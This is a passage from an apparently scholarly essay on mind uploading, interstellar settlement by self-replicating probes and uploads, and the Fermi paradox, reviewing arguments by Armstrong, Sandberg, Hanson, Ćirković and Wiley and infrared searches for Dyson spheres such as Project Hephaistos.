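The figure depends mostly on the assumption that a replicator weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that one can be this small because an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, and it can't make a computer chip. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself. With a replicator that heavy, the same launches would need all the Sun's light for 11,400 years.

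For a civilisation with a Dyson sphere, the weight of the payload hardly matters when settling nearby stars. It could send a 100-tonne factory to each of the 10,000 stars within 100 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, launching 28 tonnes for every tonne that arrives so that a fusion rocket can stop it. Assuming Armstrong and Sandberg's energy losses, all the launches would take a fifth of a second of the Sun's output. Without a Dyson sphere, they would take at least 20,000 years of humanity's current energy use. A civilisation like ours could reasonably decide that interstellar settlement takes too much energy, but one that captures its star's output would need another reason to stay at home.

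### It takes only one faction

A civilisation might still spread even if most of its uploads were content at home. When Centauri Dreams wrote about *Against the Empire* in 2008, readers objected that some groups will always think they could live better by themselves, and that a single exception to staying at home would take over the galaxy. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2018) makes a similar argument about a civilisation that has already filled its galaxy. With self-replicating ships that took few resources to build, "even the mildest preference for expansion" at any one of its 10¹¹ solar systems would be enough to take the civilisation to other galaxies. If each system independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a preference, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10⁴³.

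Even within one star system, a tiny faction could launch a 100-tonne factory. A trillion efficient uploads, each using 100 watts of sunlight, could power the launch by pausing themselves for about two and a half years. They would be only one in four trillion of the uploads the Sun could support.

Once settlers have left, selection can act on how they expand. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumes that settlers want different things, that each colony decides for itself, and that an empty system belongs to whoever arrives first. After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If, on average, more than one ship from each colony survived to found another, some colonists could get ahead by leaving a little earlier or flying a little further. The frontier therefore speeds up until an average of exactly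 one ship per colony survives to found another.

Hanson also finds that the most successful settlers would not leave in a hurry, because waiting while an economy is still growing fast lets it launch a much bigger fleet. He concludes that such settlers would probably stay in the solar system until growth slowed.

Hanson's economy of copies counts against Ćirković's view that software minds escape natural selection, and so do interstellar colonies, because they can also differ and multiply at different rates. The delay in messages between stars would help them to differ. If the settlers at Proxima ran at 1,000 times our speed, they would experience 4,200 years between sending a message home and its arrival, and their views could change in that time.

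Armstrong and Sandberg's better reply is that selection needs many generations. If probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, two or three generations could reach everywhere. Suppose each bold colony starts two new ones and each cautious colony starts an average of one and a half. After 38 generations, the bold would outnumber the cautious by 56,000 to one, but after two generations by less than two to one. But according to *Space races*, the plan for long jumps isn't designed for speed, so rival factions in a hurry might behave differently.

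The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) estimates how much territory a civilisation would gain by putting speed first. In its example, two neighbouring civilisations start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If each star goes to whoever arrives first and the Locusts are 1% faster, the Eudaimonians get a ball of space with a radius about 50 times the original distance between the two civilisations, so neighbours 1,000 light years apart would divide a galaxy fairly evenly. If the Locusts were 10% faster, the radius would be only about five times that distance. In either case, the faster side takes nearly everything over very long distances.

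But the Eudaimonians need not expand more slowly. Launching ships takes a tiny part of a star's energy output, so they could send out the next wave first and then use the remaining energy to live pleasant lives.

### Can a government keep everyone at home?

Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that what sort of people settle space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate at a crucial time. Sandberg and colleagues think advanced civilisations could coordinate very well. They note that people have learned to cooperate on ever larger scales, and that a young civilisation may need one overall authority to survive its own weapons.

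Uploads should be easier to police than living people, since whoever runs their computers could inspect or pause them. A government might also notice a 2,800-tonne ship leaving at a tenth of the speed of light, but if probes could weigh a few grams, it would have to watch everyone. Ćirković opposes empires partly because they encourage tyranny, but a compact civilisation that let nobody leave might have to be quite tyrannical too.

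The authorities could let people go and pursue them, but they might never catch a fast enough probe. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government worried about this would send its own probes everywhere first, to sit quietly and stop others from building. Even a government that wanted to prevent expansion might therefore expand. A civilisation might also send probes everywhere because it feared that aliens would get there first.

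In his review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković mentions another possibility, that compact civilisations might contain aggressive neighbours. He connects this with the idea that rapid growth is unsustainable, so most civilisations would spread very slowly, if at all. Containment could work only if the compact civilisations had machines near enough to the aggressor, so they would again have to send some out.

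The home civilisation might control probes more easily than any people on them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that one decision-maker could fix the probes' programming before launch and make it unchangeable. That suits an archive or a police probe, but uploads would gain little from a colony where they could never change their minds. Sending machines and keeping the minds at home would avoid most of the drift that Hanson's argument relies on.

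### Quiet probes

Ivliev argued in June 2026 that a civilisation could do nearly all its computing at home and still send out small, slow probes carrying archives, instruments, genetic records and perhaps minds. It would launch about one a year for 10,000 years, one for each star within 100 light years. If each successful probe led to two or three more launches from local material, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Ivliev wants strict limits on copying and a way to shut down any outpost. The shutdown mechanism would have to be built in, since an order from home could take a century to arrive.

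His case is strongest against the claim that every advanced civilisation stays at home. Even Smart's inward civilisations would have something to lose in a local disaster, and they could guard against one using almost none of their resources. His case is much weaker as a guide to how many uploads would leave, because a civilisation could have a billion outposts while all its inhabitants stayed around one star.

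The outposts would mostly be on bare rock. Ivliev expects their builders to use airless bodies, observe living worlds without landing, and avoid introducing life to any planet that isn't sterile. Uploads need only material for computers, light to power them and somewhere to release heat, so they have little use for an Earth-like planet. At the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, one square kilometre of collectors would support about 14 million uploads on hardware as efficient as a brain, but only 10 to 39 on today's chips. With efficient hardware, a colony with the population of a large country could fit on an asteroid without visibly altering its star. Ćirković's worry about ruined planets would then apply mainly to civilisations that want biological settlers.

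Building a full Dyson sphere without harming the Earth would take more care. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would use less than 0.1% of the solar system's planetary mass, so the builders could leave every living planet intact. But collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block the Earth's daylight. The swarm would still warm the Earth with infrared, which plants can't use. The builders could leave a moving gap to let sunlight through to the Earth and lose very little energy, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

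A quiet outpost would leave almost all of its star's light unused, and a civilisation that uses more energy might arrive later and want it. The outpost could then give way or build enough machinery to defend the system.

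## What does the absence of visible aliens tell us?

Uploading makes star travel easier, which makes the lack of alien visitors, known as the Fermi paradox, harder to explain. But it could also help account for their absence, because uploaded civilisations might become small, efficient communities of software that nobody would notice from a distance. Telescopes can test part of this, because a civilisation that runs on starlight has to give off heat.

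### From easy travel to an empty galaxy

Wiley (2015), in *Mind Uploading and The Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, argues from uploading to the conclusion that humanity is nearly alone:

1. Most intelligent species develop AI and uploading early. On Earth they will probably arrive a few thousand years after farming, which is almost no time in the history of a galaxy.
2. Most species therefore have both before they can travel to the stars.
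3. Star travel is extremely difficult for living bodies.
4. It is much easier for software and robots, which could settle the whole galaxy in a few million years.
5. Once software can travel, there is no point in sending living crews, so the difficulty of sending them holds nobody back.
6. If technological species were common, some would have reached our solar system many times by now, and more would keep arriving.
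7. We see none, so technological species are extremely rare and we are almost alone in the galaxy.

Wiley adds that humanity has a duty to spread between the stars, because the galaxy might otherwise lose its only conscious minds.

The argument depends less on uploading than he suggests. Tipler reached much the same conclusion by considering self-replicating probes. Uploading counters the objection that the trip is too hard, but AI built from scratch counters it too, so the argument would stand even if no species ever uploaded its minds.

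Step 1 is a generalisation from one species. Wiley defends it by assuming that humanity is typical of intelligent species, although he concludes that such species hardly exist. The two claims are consistent, because humanity could be highly unusual among living things and still typical of the intelligent ones, but nobody can check the assumption.

The sixth step is the weakest, because visitors might have come without our noticing. Ivliev argues that quiet probes are so cheap that some old civilisation would certainly have sent them. Since we have found none, he concludes that stable civilisations with self-sustaining space industries probably never arose within reach of us. But his probes weigh about 10 kilograms, and spacecraft have closely examined only about twenty of the million or more known asteroids. If his probes are as quiet as he says, our failure to find one is weak evidence that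 none are here.

### One exception is enough

Civilisations may be common but stay at home. The main objection is that nearly all of them would have to do so, which writers on the paradox call the non-exclusivity problem. In a longer version of his article, *Mind Uploading and the Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (2018), Wiley calls Smart's idea of inward-moving civilisations tantalising but thinks it fails for this reason.

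Suppose 1,000 civilisations have arisen in the galaxy, and each had a 99% chance of staying quiet for good. The chance that all of them did is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of total silence, each would need to be 99.93% likely to stay quiet. If each civilisation lasts 10 million years, the chance of one of its factions breaking the silence would have to be below about one in 14 million per thousand years.

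That arithmetic treats the civilisations as independent. If the same cause kept all of them at home, the absence of a thousand would be no harder to explain than the absence of one. Ćirković suggests such a cause, the pursuit of efficiency, which he thinks is the normal path for any advanced civilisation. But a small faction within one of them could still leave.

Ćirković and Bradbury accept the test, and complain that theories in which civilisations destroy themselves or are wiped out by natural disasters usually fail it. They also suggest that the best answer may be a combination of partial explanations, which would make the silence much easier to explain. If life's difficulties cut the thousand civilisations to ten, each would need only a 93% chance of staying quiet for there to be an even chance that all ten did.

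We may also see no aliens because the civilisations that do expand fail to settle the whole galaxy. Ivliev describes a model by Geoffrey Landis in which settlers can travel only a limited distance and some colonies never send out ships of their own. Settlement then spreads in patches, and we might live in a gap between them. Uploading makes this explanation less likely, because travellers who can pause for a thousand years can cross wider gaps.

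### Can an efficient civilisation hide?

Ćirković argues that astronomers have found no aliens because they have been looking for the wrong sort of civilisation. A compact one would build no empire to notice and would have little reason to waste power on beacons. He and Bradbury want to abandon or heavily revise Kardashev's energy scale. They recall that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky doubted in 1971 that radio searches could work, because astronomers couldn't tell an advanced civilisation's signal from random noise.

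Heat is harder to hide than radio signals, because a Dyson sphere has to radiate as much energy as it absorbs. Better computers get more thinking out of the same starlight, but they don't reduce the heat the sphere gives off. An efficient civilisation can still be hard to see if it uses only a little of its star's light, or if its outer surface is at a temperature that surveys don't cover.

### Looking for heat around stars

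The first surveys used IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) reports that a Japanese team found no likely Dyson spheres around 365 Sun-like stars within 80 light years. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, searched a catalogue of 250,000 infrared sources covering 96% of the sky. He could have spotted a sphere as bright as the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a region with a million Sun-like stars. He found only a few candidates, all ambiguous.

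Later surveys used a much more sensitive satellite, WISE, and distances from the European telescope Gaia. In a Swedish-led programme named Project Hephaistos, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, worked out how a star would look if a Dyson sphere at a given temperature blocked part of its light, and counted the stars that fitted. For spheres at 300 K, about room temperature, they got these results for the 265,724 stars within 330 light years:

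| Share of starlight captured | Stars that fit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 50% | 19 in 100,000 | about 50 |
| 10% | 660 in 100,000 | about 1,750 |

These are upper limits, since dust around a star also absorbs light and glows in the infrared. All five stars in the top row sit in dusty clouds and are probably young. The survey could not rule out anything that absorbs less than about 1% of a star's light.

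With solar panels that are 20% efficient, an upload on hardware as efficient as a brain needs 100 watts of sunlight, so 1% of the Sun's light would run about 4 × 10²² uploads, the same as the number of living people the whole Sun could feed. No survey so far would single out a star because a civilisation was using 1% of its light.

The survey also covered only temperatures between 100 and 1,000 K. Around a star like the Sun, that means spheres with radii between about 0.15 and 15 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. This range excludes Garrett's cold haloes, at 28 K or less, and the hottest of the small spheres that Wright thinks make the best use of material.

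### Seven candidates

In 2024 the same programme searched for individual Dyson spheres, starting with about five million stars within 1,000 light years (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024, *Project Hephaistos*). WISE had detected about 320,000 of these stars at both of its longest wavelengths, where a Dyson sphere would stand out. The team compared them with 220,745 model spheres and kept the 11,000 stars that fitted well. After removing stars in dusty clouds, weak detections and obvious blends, they had seven left. All were red dwarfs, the smallest and dimmest kind of ordinary star, and each seemed to have a sphere capturing 7 to 17% of its light.

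Something behind the star might have been producing the heat. WISE cannot separate objects less than 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and some distant galaxies are so dusty that they shine almost entirely in the infrared. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reports observations of candidate G with networks of radio telescopes. The radio source near it turned out to be an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

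Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other six and three later additions against older images. They found strong signs of a background object for B and C, suggestive signs for A, and nothing obvious for D, E or F.

The James Webb Space Telescope, which sees much finer detail, observed two of these clean-looking candidates. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that each star has a galaxy billions of light years behind it, about one arcsecond away in the sky, that accounts for the extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere around either star would appear over a hundred times smaller than that gap. Five of the seven candidates therefore have a likely explanation, candidate A probably has one, and only candidate F has no explanation of its own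 yet. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies could account for all seven.

They also explain why the 2024 estimate of such coincidences was too low. About 1.2 stars in 100,000 should have a suitable galaxy close behind them. Suazo and colleagues applied that rate only to the stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, about 200,000 by Zackrisson's figure, which would give two or three cases. But the galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. The rate gives about 60 cases when applied to all five million stars, although other checks would have caught many of those.

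Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars themselves look like ordinary adult red dwarfs. This fits a chance alignment with a galaxy, but it would also fit a real Dyson sphere.

### Looking at whole galaxies

If settlers can cross a galaxy in a few million years, a single spacefaring species should soon fill it. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, use this argument to justify searching other galaxies. They add that building Dyson spheres looks much harder than travelling between stars. Humanity would need to scale up its solar panels about 10¹⁷ times to surround the Sun, but our most distant probes would need to travel only a few thousand times farther to cover the distance to the nearest star.

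A search of about 100,000 galaxies found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty gave off enough infrared light that the figure could be above 50%, but young stars and dust can produce the same glow. A 2016 search by Brian Lacki covered about three million galaxies but could have detected only those completely hidden behind screens barely warmer than empty space.

Two papers from 2026 have pushed the limits much lower. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses about 20,000 galaxies and puts the captured share of starlight below 1.7 to 2.9%, depending on temperature. The calculation assumes that a galaxy has as much starlight as the Milky Way. The sample also excludes galaxies whose colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, which removes confusing cases but would also exclude a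 galaxy full of Dyson spheres.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) covers only 129 galaxies but models the stars, dust and black hole in each one. Dyson spheres should dim a galaxy's visible light and add infrared, so the team fitted 24 wavelength bands together. They ran 1,419 tests, most with an artificial swarm of Dyson spheres added to a galaxy's data. They could detect swarms that captured at least 4 to 5% of the starlight in old, quiet galaxies, or about 20% in galaxies still forming stars. They found no good evidence of a swarm in the original data for any of the 129 galaxies.

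Even 4% of the starlight in a galaxy like the Milky Way would run more than 10³⁴ uploads at 100 watts each. Curtis and colleagues estimate that astronomers in a neighbouring galaxy, using the same method on our part of the Milky Way, would notice us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 16 to 33 light years.

A civilisation could also capture most of a galaxy's stars without capturing much of its light. Red dwarfs are the most common and longest-lived stars, but rare bright stars produce most of the light. Lacki pointed out in 2019 that a civilisation planning for the long term might prefer red dwarfs.

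### What the silence is evidence for

If a share f of galaxies had a detectable swarm, the chance of finding none in N galaxies would be (1 − f)^N, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/N. Curtis and colleagues found none in 129 galaxies and conclude that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. Their limit is slightly weaker than 3/129, or 2.3%, because their method would miss some swarms. A search with perfect detection would need only about 115 galaxies to set the same limit.

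Bayes' rule turns this into an update of one's beliefs. Take three possibilities, and for illustration give each the same starting chance:

- **Empty:** civilisations able to capture much of a galaxy's light are too rare to appear in the sample.
- **Bright:** 5% of galaxies have a swarm capturing a quarter of their light.
- **Hidden:** civilisations are common, but all of them stay small or dark.

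If Bright is true, the chance of finding nothing is 0.95 to the power of 115, or about 0.3%. If Empty or Hidden is true, it is 100%. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching figure, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the third column below. The last column repeats the calculation for a version of Hidden in which one galaxy in 100 has a bright civilisation, which lowers the chance of finding nothing to about 31%.

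| Possibility | Before | After, if nobody breaks the rule | After, if one galaxy in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 33% | 49.9% | 76% |
| Bright | 33% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Hidden | 33% | 49.9% | 24% |

The search almost eliminates Bright but can't separate Empty from a version of Hidden in which every civilisation stays hidden, because both predict that astronomers will find nothing. Finding nothing favours Empty over Hidden only to the extent that hidden civilisations would sometimes be detectable, which is why the non-exclusivity problem matters so much. Griffith's larger sample allows very few civilisations that use over 85% of their galaxy's starlight. If just one galaxy in 10,000 had such a civilisation, the chance of finding none in 100,000 galaxies would be about 1 in 22,000.

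The answer also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Ivliev cites an argument by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that estimates of how easily life begins are so uncertain that we could well be alone in the observable universe. Someone who finds this convincing should give Empty a starting probability far above a third, and would then not be surprised that we see no aliens.

The sky could be empty because civilisations almost never arise, or because they arise often and soon die. Garrett has suggested that rapid advances in AI could destroy most civilisations before they settle other planets. Infrared surveys can't distinguish between these two explanations, but finding life elsewhere might help. If simple life had begun independently on Mars, the early steps towards civilisation would look easy, and whatever prevents visible civilisations would more probably come later, possibly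 in our own future.

We can infer very little about uploading itself from the absence of visible aliens. It is evidence that uploading civilisations are rare if uploads usually build as many computers as they can, but not if they usually live modestly around one star. If no other civilisations exist, their absence gives us no evidence about what they would have done.

A confirmed Dyson sphere would be much more informative. One sphere among the five million stars that Suazo and colleagues searched would suggest about 40,000 in the galaxy, if our neighbourhood is typical. It would also make the lack of visitors harder to explain, since a ship at a tenth of light speed could reach us from anywhere in that region within 10,000 years. Dyson warned that heat alone wouldn't prove that anyone had built the object, so astronomers would need some other sign of technology. Its temperature might then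 hint at who lived there. A surface near 300 K could belong to habitats for living people, while 20 K or 1,500 K would make much more sense for computers.
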